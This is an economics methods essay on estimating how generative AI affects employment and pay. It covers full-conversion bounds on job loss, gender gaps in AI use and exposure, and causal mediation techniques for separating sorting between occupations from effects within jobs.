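With enough controls, many estimates of AI's effect on employment are no longer distinguishable from zero. These null results can have margins of error wide enough to include a large effect, so they don't necessarily show that AI has displaced nobody, though people may read them that way. Meng and Chen calculate how large an effect those margins can include.

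Their benchmark is full conversion, in which employers turn all the working time that AI saves into fewer jobs. US workers spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. For the survey dates that Meng and Chen use, each hour spent with AI saved about 0.36 of an hour. If staff in an occupation did 10% of their work with AI, full conversion would therefore cut its employment by about 3.6%. The general formula is:

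Change in log employment = −q × share of working hours spent using AI

Here q is the job loss for each unit of AI time, and full conversion means that q is 0.36.

Meng and Chen then re-estimated a comparison by Yale's Budget Lab, using the household survey from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew about 1.3% more than in the others (range −5.0% to +7.6%). To convert this to q, they assumed that workers' use of AI is proportional to the exposure score. Their figures imply that the more exposed occupations did about 13 percentage points more of their work with AI. Full conversion would have lowered their relative employment by about 13% × 0.36, or 4.6%. The bottom of the range, −5.0%, corresponds to a q of 0.39.

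The upper limit of 0.39 is above the benchmark of 0.36, so the null result is compatible with employers having turned every hour saved into job cuts. A second comparison is also compatible with this, with an upper limit of 0.45 and a benchmark of 0.35. Neither result suggests that employers did this, and both central estimates are slightly on the side of job growth, but the comparisons are too imprecise to rule out full conversion into job cuts.

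The conclusion depends heavily on how much AI use differs between occupations. Across 22 broad occupation groups, AI hours rise with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as the calculation assumes. If the same were true of detailed occupations, the gap in AI use between the two sets of occupations would be much smaller, and the upper limit on q would rise from 0.39 to about 1.7. Comparing more and less exposed occupations shows little about AI's effects if both use it to a similar extent. Meng and Chen warn that data on broad groups cannot establish the pattern for detailed occupations.

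The calculation also assumes that every occupation responds to AI time the same way, and that displaced workers don't move into the comparison group. Meng and Chen chose several of its settings after seeing the results. In one version, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, they originally excluded full conversion, but could no longer do so after increasing the number of random simulations from 499 to nearly 2 million. The limit is now 0.38.

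The same benchmark applies to the employer-survey regressions, where full conversion would produce a coefficient of about −0.012 to −0.014. Without intercepts for broad groups, the estimate is −0.027, about twice that, so time savings alone are unlikely to account for it. With the intercepts, the estimate is −0.007, and its range includes both zero and full conversion. If the coefficient stayed the same, its standard error would have to fall by 51% to 64% to exclude full conversion.

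## What do controls do to gaps between groups in AI use and exposure?

Many studies measure which groups use AI most or hold the jobs it could do. These results don't show who has gained or lost from AI, though readers often treat them as a forecast of whose pay it will raise or cut. Use and exposure are also different measures, and controlling for occupation affects the gaps in each differently. Women use generative AI less than men do, even in the same occupation and workplace, but they hold more of the jobs that are exposed to it.

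### Using AI and being affected by it

Bick and colleagues asked US workers between August 2025 and May 2026 which of their tasks they did with generative AI, then compared the answers with what exposure scores would predict. The scores predicted that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would use it at work, but only 8% did. They predicted 52% for both bank tellers and chief executives, but 18% of tellers and 80% of chief executives used it. Bick and colleagues suggest that standardised workflows and rules about confidential data keep clerical workers from using AI more, perhaps along with limited technology skills or weak incentives. But AI can still change the jobs of people who never use it, for example if software that answers the phone replaces a receptionist.

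Suppose 80 of 100 men are managers and 20 are receptionists, while 60 of 100 women are managers and 40 are receptionists. Men and women in the same occupation use AI at the same rate, 80% for managers and 10% for receptionists. Only receptionists are highly exposed, and AI lowers their pay by $2 an hour.

| Outcome | Men | Women | Overall gap | Gap within the same occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
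| Use AI | 66% | 52% | Women 14 points lower | None |
| Hold a highly exposed job | 20% | 40% | Women 20 points higher | None |
| Average hourly pay lost to AI | $0.40 | $0.80 | Women lose twice as much | None |

Controlling for occupation removes the gaps between men and women in AI use, AI exposure and AI's effect on pay. For use, this shows that the gap comes entirely from the jobs that men and women hold. For exposure, it happens automatically, because everyone in an occupation has the same score. For pay, the control hides the fact that AI reduced women's pay by twice as much as men's.

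Fortune (2026) makes a similar comparison with the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used. Women's entry-level employment has grown more slowly than men's, and women are twice as likely as men to hold highly exposed jobs. The article argues that if AI were driving the difference in growth, it would widen as exposure rises, but it is about the same at every level. This suggests that AI has not hurt women more than men in similarly exposed jobs, but the comparison leaves out the effect of women holding more of the exposed jobs. In the payroll study, young people's employment fell by 11% in exposed jobs and grew by 10% in the others. At those rates, if 40% of young women and 20% of young men had started in exposed jobs, women's employment would have grown by 1.6% and men's by 5.8%, even with no gap between the sexes at any level of exposure.

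### Who uses generative AI

Ethier (2026), in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*, summarises a review by Cranney, Delecourt and Koning of 76 sources from more than 100 countries. In the studies that covered both sexes, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, a gap of 8.5 percentage points that made men 22% more likely to use it. The relative gap has narrowed, but has stayed at about 16% since early 2025. Cranney and colleagues argue that it shrinks as people become familiar with the tools, but that institutional and social barriers will keep it from closing on its own. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey, also found employed men somewhat more likely than employed women to use chatbots for work.

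The gaps by education and income are larger. In a US survey from December 2024, nearly 50% of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 37% of those with only a college degree and about 20% of those without one (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*). Use rose from about 20% among people earning under $50,000 a year to nearly 50% among those earning over $200,000. These are raw differences, and some of them must reflect the kinds of work that graduates and high earners do.

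The most detailed adjusted figures come from Denmark, though they are older. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 people in 11 exposed occupations between November 2023 and January 2024. About 40% had used ChatGPT for work. The table shows the gaps in this use between workers, in percentage points, as Humlum and Vestergaard added controls.

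| Difference between workers | Same occupation | Also similar in the other traits | Also same workplace and similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | −16 | −14 | −12 |
| Ten years older | −7 | −7 | −5 |
| Ten more years in the occupation | −14 | −6 | −3 |
| Earnings twice as high | +1.5 | +6 | +3 |

More than half of the experience gap disappears when the comparison accounts for age and other traits, since experienced workers are also older. The earnings gap grows. Higher earners are more likely to use ChatGPT than other workers of the same age and experience, but the raw comparison obscures this because young workers use it more and earn less. Humlum and Vestergaard take this as a sign that more able workers adopt first, so workers with less expertise may need help to benefit.

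The gender gap barely depends on any of these traits. Women were about as optimistic as men about how much time ChatGPT could save. Among people who said it could halve the time a task takes but didn't plan to use it, 45% of women said they needed training, while men more often mentioned employer restrictions and confidential data.

### Why a small adjusted gap does not show equal access

A gap within an occupation cannot be explained by women holding jobs in which AI is less useful. The Danish gap is still 12 points, down from 16, after also accounting for employer and tasks, so most of it must come from something else, such as training, confidence or how managers treat individual staff.

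But the 12-point gap is not a better measure of unequal access than the 16-point gap. If managers give men more of the tasks that suit ChatGPT, or if women more often work for employers that offer no training, the controls in the final column remove those inequalities from the measured gap. In later work, Humlum and Vestergaard leave workers' task mix out of their main comparison of employer policies because chatbots may have changed it.

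Access can be very unequal even when the adjusted gap is zero. In the example of managers and receptionists, the employer may have bought AI licences and training mainly for managers. Men and women in the same job then have equal access, but women have less access overall because more of them are receptionists.

Some controls remove the gap because they are partly a result of using AI. Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues (2024), in *The gen AI gender gap*, surveyed 890 heads of US households in February 2024 and found that 50% of men and 37% of women had used generative AI in the past year. They controlled for different sets of variables:

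| Controls | Gender gap in use, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Age, education, income, race, work status and similar traits | 10.4 |
| These traits, plus privacy concerns and trust | 7.5 |
| These traits, plus expected benefits and risks for one's job | 8.4 |
| These traits, plus self-rated knowledge of generative AI | 0.5 |

Aldasoro and colleagues then applied Gelbach's method. Knowledge accounted for about 74% of the fall in the gap, and the other two sets of attitudes each accounted for about half of the rest.

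This doesn't show that teaching women about AI would close three-quarters of the gap. People learn about AI by using it, as Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose everyone who uses AI rates their knowledge at 5 out of 7 and everyone who doesn't rates it at 2. Men and women with the same rating would then use AI at the same rate, so controlling for knowledge would remove the whole gap, whatever had kept more women from trying AI. Gelbach's method can't correct this, because it deals with the order in which controls are added, and the problem here is the choice of control.

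Other evidence suggests that information and access alone are not enough to close gaps in AI use. In the Danish survey, Humlum and Vestergaard told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. This changed the workers' beliefs, but not their use of ChatGPT over the next two weeks. Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) report in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* that the gender gap persists even when men and women have equal access.

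A control can also explain little of the variation in AI use even when the gap between groups is large. Bick and colleagues found that a worker's task accounts for about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Adding sex, race, age and education raises this only to 13%, while a separate intercept for each worker raises it to 44%. Group differences could still be large. If half of all workers used AI and women were 12 percentage points less likely to use it than men, sex would explain only about 1.4% of the variation, because most of the variation would be among people of the same sex.

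### Employers can narrow the gap

Employer policy affects which workers use chatbots as well as how many. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that employers' investments narrowed demographic gaps in chatbot use in the late-2024 Danish survey. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, women were about 12 percentage points less likely to have used them than comparable men in the same occupation. Where employers did, the gender gap was 5 points and the age gap was about 40% smaller. Training programmes brought the gender gap down to 3.6 points.

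Some of this narrowing is arithmetic, because a large gap is harder to sustain when most workers have tried the tool. A typical worker had an 83% chance of having used a chatbot where the employer encouraged it, compared with 47% elsewhere. For frequent use, encouragement without training may have widened the gender gap. Employers also weren't randomly assigned their policies, although firms' age, size and productivity explain very little of which ones encourage chatbots. Still, training seems a promising way to narrow the gap, since it is what women most often said they lacked.

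### Who is exposed

Women are less likely than men to use AI but more likely to hold jobs exposed to it. In *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*, Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues (2026) examined records on 2.5 million Swedish workers from 2021, before ChatGPT. On an exposure scale from 0 to 1, women averaged 0.55 and men 0.45. Controlling for education, experience, industry, region, firm and other characteristics shrank this gap from 0.10 to under 0.04, mostly because women and men have different education and work in different industries.

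The 10-point gap is more useful for predicting how AI will affect women's pay relative to men's, because AI will affect the jobs women hold, not the jobs they would hold if they had the same education and industries as men. The smaller gap measures only how much AI exposure still differs between the occupations of women and men with similar backgrounds and employers.

Controlling for AI exposure makes the gender pay gap look larger. Swedish women earned 8.7% less than men, but 15.4% less than men in equally exposed occupations. More exposed occupations paid better in 2021, so women's concentration in them had been narrowing the overall pay gap. Gardberg and colleagues simulate an AI effect on wages of 3% a year for five years. The pay gap shrinks by almost a fifth if AI raises wages everywhere, and widens by almost a fifth if AI lowers them. The simulation keeps everyone in their 2021 occupation,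 so it leaves out any losses from moving into worse jobs.

*AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) scored occupations by how often conversations with Claude involved their tasks. Women were more exposed than men overall, but the difference was negligible among highly educated workers. The overall gap therefore overstates the difference among highly educated workers and understates it among the rest.

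### Why AI users earn more

The 4% to 9% earnings premium of Danish chatbot users predated ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to the debate about computers. In 1993, the economist Alan Krueger documented a wage premium for computer users, and DiNardo and Pischke responded by showing that pencil users earned a similar premium.

Controlling for occupation doesn't remove a pay premium that AI users had before they started using AI. The Danish premium comes from comparing people in the same occupation and of similar age, sex and experience. Suppose that, among analysts, those who now use AI earned $44 an hour in 2022 and the others earned $40, and that nobody's pay has changed since. Comparing analysts with each other shows a 10% premium for AI users, although AI raised nobody's pay. Comparing each person's pay with their own pay in 2022 correctly gives zero.

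The premium can also persist while AI lowers everyone's pay, which would be consistent with the fall in relative pay that Azar and colleagues found in exposed jobs. If AI cut all the analysts' pay by 5%, users would earn $41.80 and non-users $38. Users would still earn 10% more than non-users, so AI would appear to benefit them in a study that looked only at this gap.

CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium* reports a survey by the pay-data company Payscale in which more than 60% of companies had changed job listings to look for workers with AI skills. Many of those companies were not offering extra pay.

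The gender gap in use has therefore probably had little effect on the gender pay gap so far. Even if AI caused the whole 9% premium, a 12-point gap in use would lower women's average pay relative to men's by only about 1%. With the 2% upper limit from the Danish estimates, the difference would be at most about 0.25%. But Aldasoro and colleagues warn that men's greater use would widen the pay gap if AI came to raise wages.

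### What an average across exposed workers conceals

Controlling for group membership doesn't show how AI affects each group. Suppose AI lowers women's pay by $2 an hour and doesn't change men's, and that half of both the exposed and the unexposed workers are women. A regression that controls for sex allows men and women to have different average pay, but estimates a single AI effect for both. It would estimate a loss of $1, which is wrong for both groups. To find the difference, the researcher has to estimate the effect separately for each group.

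Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 US occupations, which cover 96% of the workforce, on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. Occupations more exposed to AI tend to score higher. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. On average, then, exposed workers are in a relatively good position to find other work.

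Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate in a summary that 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations with high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt. Most of them do clerical and administrative work, and 86% are women. They have less capacity to adapt because of limited savings, older age, few local opportunities or narrow skills. The size of the group is uncertain, since another version of the paper by Manning and Aguirre puts it at 3.3 million, or 2.5%. According to both versions, exposure does not mean a worker will lose their job.

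If everyone had started on the same pay, and AI cut the pay of these 6.1 million people by 20% and raised that of the other 31 million highly exposed workers by 4%, the average change would be about zero, and a study of all exposed workers would find no effect. Separate estimates by sex would show some of the loss, but would still average the clerical workers with women in exposed professional jobs, many of whom could find other work more easily. Manning and Aguirre's index has a similar limit because it gives one score to a whole occupation, so a receptionist with savings gets the same score as one without.

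Studies that compare AI users with non-users may also miss these workers' losses because clerical workers often don't use AI, so many of those it harms would be in the comparison group. If a company replaced its receptionists with an automated phone system, the receptionists' lost earnings would lower the average for non-users and make AI users appear to be doing better.

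## Can the sorting effect be separated from the effect within jobs?

The total effect of AI on pay is sometimes not enough to choose a policy. If exposed workers lose money because their occupation now pays less, a higher wage floor might help them. If they lose it because AI pushed them into a worse occupation, help with retraining might do more. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to know what people would have earned in occupations they don't hold. Several statistical methods can estimate this, but all of them depend on knowing why people hold the jobs they do, and most data on AI and pay don't include that information.

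### What it means to hold occupation fixed

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a survey of work by the biostatistician behind many of these ideas, describes several definitions of a direct effect. Each compares outcomes under two values of a cause while something else "remained unchanged", but they differ in what "unchanged" means.

Let Y(a, m) be a worker's pay if their exposure to AI is a (1 for exposed, 0 for not) and their occupation is m. Let M(a) be the occupation they would hold at exposure a. Let G(a) be an occupation drawn at random from those that similar workers would hold at exposure a.

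To see how the definitions differ, suppose AI again moves the 15 lower-paid analysts into clerk jobs at $25 an hour. This time it also raises analyst pay by $2, so the 45 remaining analysts earn $44, and mean pay falls from $34.00 to $33.55. Suppose also that anyone would earn $25 as a clerk, and that the original clerks could earn $34 as analysts without AI and $36 with it. Each formula below is an average over all workers.

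| Effect | Formula | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Everything AI does to pay | −$0.45 |
| Controlled direct effect | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | What AI would do to pay if everyone had to work in occupation m | +$2.00 for analysts, $0 for clerks |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | What AI would do to pay if each person kept the occupation they would have had without it | +$1.20 |
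| Natural indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | What AI does to pay only by moving people between occupations | −$1.65 |
| Interventional direct effect | Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0)) | What AI would do to pay if a lottery filled the analyst jobs that would exist without AI | +$1.20 |
| Interventional indirect effect | Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0)) | What happens to pay if the lottery has only as many analyst jobs as exist with AI | −$2.19 |

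The two natural effects add up to the total effect, so they answer the question most directly. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't estimate the sorting effect. With the analysts' +$2.00 and the total of −$0.45, the subtraction gives −$2.45, a much larger loss than the $1.65 due to sorting.

The interventional effects add up to −$0.99, while the total effect is −$0.45. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) calls this sum the "overall effect" to distinguish it from the total effect. The two differ here because the lottery takes analyst jobs from the best-paid analysts as often as from other analysts, whereas AI took them only from the lower-paid ones. If the lottery ran separately among workers who had the same occupation and pay before AI, the sum would be −$0.45.

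The statistician Caleb Miles objects that an interventional indirect effect can differ from zero even when no individual gained or lost by moving. If the 15 people who moved would have earned $25 in either occupation, moving did not change their pay, but the interventional indirect effect is still −$1.94 because the lottery also moves people who would lose pay. Christiane Didden, in *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework*, accepts the objection but argues that these effects can still show how much a pay gap would change if the distribution of jobs changed.

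### Why a lottery for AI is not enough

Estimating any of the direct effects requires an assumption that *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls sequential ignorability. In the notation above, with X for characteristics measured before AI, it has two parts:

Exposure is independent of Y(a, m), given X

Occupation is independent of Y(a, m), given exposure and X

If AI reached workers by lottery, the first part would hold automatically. The second part requires that, among workers with the same exposure and background, nothing unmeasured influences both their occupation and what they can earn. The lottery wouldn't guarantee this, because it doesn't assign occupations.

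Worker ability makes the two effects hard to separate because it can affect both who keeps an analyst job and what they earn in it. In the original example, where AI doesn't change the pay of any job, ability would explain the false $2 gain among the remaining analysts, even though the two groups started out identical. The researcher needs a measure of ability from before AI, such as earlier pay or job grade.

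Estimating the natural effects also requires assuming that, among workers with the same background, what a person would earn with AI in a given occupation is unrelated to the occupation they would have held without AI. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because it links two situations that the same person can't be in at once, one with AI and one without. No experiment can check it directly.

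The cross-world assumption usually fails if AI changes something else that affects both occupation and pay. For example, AI may lead employers to offer a training course that raises pay and helps people keep analyst jobs. Researchers then generally can't estimate the natural effects, even if they know who took the course, unless the course raises pay by the same amount in every occupation. They can still estimate the controlled and interventional effects, which don't need this assumption.

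### Subtracting the effect of occupation

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, describe a way to estimate the controlled direct effect, which they took from biostatistics. Political scientists often add a variable on the causal pathway to a regression and check whether the original effect disappears, which can give a biased answer. Their alternative, sequential g-estimation, uses two regressions:

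1. Regress pay on occupation, AI exposure, characteristics from before AI, and anything AI changed that affects both occupation and pay. Keep only the coefficient on occupation.
2. Subtract the estimated effect of occupation from each worker's pay, which gives what they would earn in a chosen reference occupation.
3. Regress the adjusted pay on AI exposure and the characteristics from before AI only. The coefficient on exposure is the controlled direct effect.

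In the original example, suppose the data record whether each person was a higher-paid analyst, a lower-paid analyst or a clerk before AI. In the first regression, an analyst job then pays $9 more than a clerk job for the same person. Subtracting $9 from every current analyst's pay leaves mean pay at $28.60 in both groups, so the estimated direct effect is zero, which is correct.

If the data don't record what people earned before AI, the first regression puts the premium for analyst jobs at $16.02, because it credits the job with what the better analysts would have earned anyway. The estimated direct effect is then +$1.05, the same wrong answer that an ordinary regression gives. In this example the result depends on one number:

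Direct effect = change in mean pay − premium × change in the share of analysts = −$1.35 + 0.15 × premium

Each dollar of error in the premium therefore moves the estimate by 15 cents. Acharya and colleagues recommend a similar check, which recalculates the direct effect under different amounts of unmeasured confounding between the mediator and the outcome. A study of AI and pay should report this check alongside its main estimate because few datasets measure ability well.

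Even the correct result relies on the regression's assumption that AI affects the lower-paid analysts' pay in the same way as everyone else's. The $9 premium comes entirely from these analysts, who are in analyst jobs in one group and clerk jobs in the other. If AI had also cut what they could earn as analysts, say to $31, the cut would not appear in the data, because none of those exposed to AI still has an analyst job.

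Sequential g-estimation uses two regressions because AI can affect pay through things besides occupation. Suppose AI leads employers to train 40 of every 100 workers, and the course raises pay by $3 in any occupation. The average gain of $1.20 is part of AI's direct effect. A single regression that controls for the course removes that gain from the estimate. A single regression that omits the course may count its benefits as part of the premium for analyst jobs, if people who took it were more likely to keep those jobs. Sequential g-estimation includes the course when estimating the occupation premium and omits it when estimating AI's direct effect.

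The standard version also assumes that the occupation premium doesn't depend on such variables. That assumption fails if, for example, the course is worth $5 to an analyst and $1 to a clerk. Zhou and Wodtke (2018) write that such interactions are common in the social sciences and that applications of the method typically assume them away. They propose a variant, regression-with-residuals, that allows for them.

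The guide to DirectEffects, free software for the method, uses an example about farming. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn argued that ploughs favoured men's work over women's and so shaped modern gender inequality. They found strong effects on women's employment but not on women's share of political positions, and suspected that the plough had also made countries richer, which offset the harm. The guide's estimate of the total effect on women's political share is −2.1, which is not distinguishable from zero. With national income held at its average, the estimate is −4.8 (95% range −9.4 to −0.2). Similarly, AI could have a small total effect on pay because a loss within jobs is offset by a gain from moving between jobs, or a gain within jobs by a loss from moving.

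A controlled direct effect may also reflect sorting rather than changes within jobs. In a supplement to the paper, Acharya and colleagues prove that if two variables together carry the whole effect of a cause, any direct effect that remains when one is held fixed must run through the other. Suppose AI affects pay only by moving people between occupations and to employers that pay less. With occupation held fixed, the direct effect would come entirely from people changing employers.

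### Comparing only people who would stay

Another approach is to estimate AI's effect only for people who would be in the same occupation with or without it, a group statisticians call a principal stratum. This avoids imagining what people would earn in a job they wouldn't hold. But the group's members are hard to identify because the data show each person's occupation only with AI or only without it.

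In the original example, if AI brings nobody into analyst jobs, the 45 remaining analysts in the AI group are all stayers. The other group has 60 analysts, of whom 45 would have stayed if AI had reached them, but nobody can tell which ones. If they are the best-paid 45, they average $42 and the effect on stayers is zero. If they are the lowest-paid 45, they average $39.33 and the effect is +$2.67. Researchers therefore report the range from zero to +$2.67, as with the earlier bounds on the wages of people without jobs. The true effect in this example is zero, the bottom of the range.

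Records of pay before AI can narrow the range of possible effects within jobs, since a researcher could match the remaining analysts with people who had earned the same. If AI also brings clerks into analyst jobs, the range widens or is no longer valid, because the AI group's analysts then include former clerks as well as people who were already analysts.

Comparing pay changes among people who kept their occupation removes lasting differences in pay, but not differences in growth. Suppose the lower-paid analysts would have had a $2 raise without AI and the others none. Pay growth would average 50 cents among the 60 analysts in the group without AI and zero among the 45 who remain in the AI group. The comparison would show a 50-cent loss, although AI did not change any stayer's pay.

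Even an exact estimate for stayers leaves out the 15 people who lost $9 an hour. It describes the pay scale of analyst jobs but is little use for measuring who became poorer.

### An application to the German gender pay gap

Didden uses the interventional approach to study the gender pay gap in western Germany, with 2017 survey data on 11,924 workers. Women earned €16.96 an hour on average and men €21.94, a gap of 22.7%. The analysis uses the logarithm of pay, and the gap on that scale is about 0.26.

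Didden estimates how much the observed pay gap between women and men would shrink if they had similar jobs and careers. Didden doesn't try to estimate the effect of being a woman, partly because it is unclear what changing someone's gender would mean. The approach doesn't assume that gender is unrelated to other influences on pay, but it does assume that nothing unmeasured affects both people's job characteristics and their pay.

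Didden did the calculation by simulation, after fitting models that predict each job characteristic and then pay. The simulation gave each person new values for the characteristics under study, drawn at random from the desired distribution, and predicted their pay again. It repeated this 300 times per person.

| Change in the simulation | Reduction in the gap in log pay | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
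| Women have the same job characteristics and work experience as men of similar age and education | 71.2% | 63.4 to 80.2 |
| Women have the same work experience as men of similar age and education | 26.5% | 20.9 to 32.6 |
| Women and men both have the whole sample's mix of all ten characteristics, including education | 85.6% | 69.4 to 104.0 |
| Women and men both have the whole sample's rate of full-time work | 29.8% | 20.2 to 40.0 |

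The first change would cut the gap from about 23% to about 7% of typical hourly pay. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean that women gain. Only 40% of the women worked full-time, compared with 90% of the men, and about 90% of the reduction from equalising these rates would come from men earning less per hour. Giving both sexes the same education would widen the gap.

A similar study of AI could ask how much of the pay gap between exposed and other workers would close if exposed workers had the occupations of similar people in less exposed jobs. The estimate could help in judging whether a retraining programme is worthwhile, and it wouldn't require exposure to be random. But unmeasured ability would still be a problem, and the estimate would not measure AI's sorting effect, since the gap may have existed before AI. The simulation also assumes that pay in each job stays the same however many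 people do it, but analysts' pay would probably fall if thousands of clerks retrained as analysts.

### When the treatment changes the control

Many studies of AI use difference-in-differences, which assumes that pay in the two groups being compared would have followed parallel trends without AI. That may be plausible only for people in similar occupations, since pay rises faster in some occupations than in others. But AI changes people's occupations, and *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates* (2024) notes that the usual form of the assumption implicitly rules out controls that the treatment affects.

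Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, show that estimates of the total effect can be biased whether researchers control for current occupation or leave it out. Controlling for it hides the effect of moves between occupations, while leaving it out assumes that occupation never mattered to the trend. They argue that the right control is the occupation each worker would have held without the treatment.

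Suppose that without AI, 80% of analysts would have stayed analysts and gained $1, and 20% would have become managers and gained $6, for an expected gain of $2. AI instead pushes one analyst into a clerk job at a loss of $9, so its effect on that analyst's pay is −$11. A researcher who controls for current occupation compares this analyst with analysts who became clerks without AI. If they also lost $9, the estimated effect is zero. A researcher who ignores occupation compares the analyst with everyone AI didn't reach. If 60% of them started as analysts and the other 40% are clerks whose pay didn't change, their average gain is $1.20 and the estimate is −$10.20.

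Caetano and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the missing occupation. The simpler one controls only for occupation before the treatment. This is valid if people who started in the same occupation, with the same other characteristics, would have had the same later careers whether or not they were in the treated group, or if later occupation doesn't affect the pay trend once earlier occupation is fixed. These conditions justify the baseline control recommended earlier more exactly.

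The other method uses additional information, such as earlier earnings, to predict which occupations affected workers would have moved into without AI. The researcher uses data on unaffected workers to estimate how pay growth depends on starting and later occupations, and which occupations people with a given starting job, age and earnings moved into. Together, these estimates predict each affected worker's pay growth without AI. The average effect is the average difference between affected workers' actual pay growth and this prediction.

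Caetano and colleagues test the methods on job loss, using a US survey that followed 3,231 people from 1992 to 2002, when they were roughly 30 to 45 years old. During that time, 748 of them lost a job through a layoff or workplace closure. Losing a job moved people into occupations that paid 2.6% less on average, so the treatment affected occupation, as expected. Their main estimate is that job loss reduced yearly earnings by about 7%.

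Caetano and colleagues write that their new methods give estimates about 30% smaller than traditional ones. That gap appears only in comparison with the older style of regression, which has a fixed effect for each worker and each year and put the earnings loss at almost 10% whether or not it controlled for occupation. Newer estimators that included or dropped occupation came within 3% to 4% of the main estimate, or about a quarter of a percentage point of earnings. Controlling only for earlier occupation gave a loss 9% larger than the main estimate. In this case, the type of regression affected the estimate more than the way occupation, the bad control, was handled.

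The sample contains only people with positive earnings in every survey year, so it leaves out anyone who spent a whole year without work. The methods also need data that follow the same people over time, which rules out surveys that record only current occupation. They estimate the total effect of job loss, without dividing it between lower pay in the same occupation and moves to worse occupations.

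### Letting an algorithm choose the controls

Large payroll and career datasets contain hundreds of possible controls, and researchers may want software to choose among them. Double machine learning is a popular family of methods for doing this. One version uses LASSO, a type of regression that drops variables with little predictive power, first to select the variables that best predict the outcome and then to select those that best predict the treatment. The method controls for every variable selected in either step.

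A variable changed by AI is usually a good predictor of exposure to AI. An algorithm that selects variables related to both AI and pay would probably choose current occupation, because AI affects occupation and occupation affects pay. The algorithm cannot determine whether the exposure or the occupation came first.

Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2023), in *Double machine learning and automated confounder selection*, test the method in simulations with 1,000 observations and 100 possible controls, of which 10 matter. The true effect is 1. When the 10 are ordinary confounders, the estimate is almost exactly right. When they are mediators that share unmeasured causes with the outcome, as occupation does with pay, the estimate of the direct effect is off by 0.53. Even one such variable among the 100 shifts it by 0.13. Colliders measured before the treatment also cause errors, so limiting the algorithm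 to baseline variables reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Hünermund and colleagues then used data that the economists Blau and Kahn had assembled on the US gender wage gap between 1981 and 2011. Blau and Kahn had left out marital status because it probably depends on women's decisions about work. When Hünermund and colleagues added it to the controls the algorithm could choose from, the algorithm selected it in all six survey years. The estimated wage gap was on average 10.6% larger than in a standard regression without marital status. For 2011, the estimate was about 15% instead of 13.5%.

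This example is less conclusive than the simulations because nobody knows the true gap. The survey also listed men as heads of household by default, so the researchers could identify marriage only for women. Controlling for marriage may have turned the estimate into a comparison of men with unmarried women. Still, the algorithm chose a variable that experts had excluded for good reason.

After the researcher has chosen the controls, machine learning can still be used to estimate how pay depended on age, education and occupation in 2021 without assuming straight-line relationships. Caetano and colleagues use it this way.

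### When to attempt the separation

Separating the two effects is worth attempting if the data follow the same people from before generative AI spread and record their occupation, employer and pay throughout. Several years of earlier earnings would help measure ability. Data on people who changed occupation for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as the closure of a whole workplace, would also help, because their change in pay gives a better estimate of what the occupation itself pays. The Danish government records that Humlum and Vestergaard used come close to providing such data, unlike the averages by occupation or job group in Azar and colleagues' estimates.

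The researcher should then report the direct effect for a range of plausible occupation premiums. In the original example, premiums from $9 to $16 give a direct effect from zero to +$1.05 and a sorting effect from −$1.35 to −$2.40. Sorting therefore lowered pay at every premium in this range, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

If the data record occupation only after AI arrived, or include little information about why people changed jobs, only an estimate of the total effect is defensible. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) describes the total effect as the easiest causal relationship to interpret, define and estimate. Estimating it for AI still requires a comparison group that would have fared similarly without AI, and the disputes over interest rates and remote work show that such a group is hard to find. Estimating the direct effect requires the same kind of comparison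 group and an account of how people came to hold their jobs.

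## How should the distributional harms of AI be measured?

To find out whether AI has made people poorer, a researcher should group workers by the jobs they held before generative AI spread and follow them wherever they went afterwards, including those who stopped working. This gives the total effect if these workers and the comparison group would have fared similarly without AI. Two studies of earlier economic changes use this design. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) tracks American workers from 1992 to 2007 as imports from China grew. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) tracks Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 as some occupations shrank. People who had no job before AI are harder to study and need a different approach.

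### Name the question first

Whom to study and what to measure depend on the question. To estimate how much workers have lost in total, a study should cover everyone who had a job in 2022, whatever they do now, and use their income as the main outcome. To test whether people get equal pay for the same work, it should cover people who now do the same work and compare their hourly pay. Current occupation is a reasonable control in the second case, as in the equal-pay claim discussed earlier.

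### Fix workers' circumstances before AI

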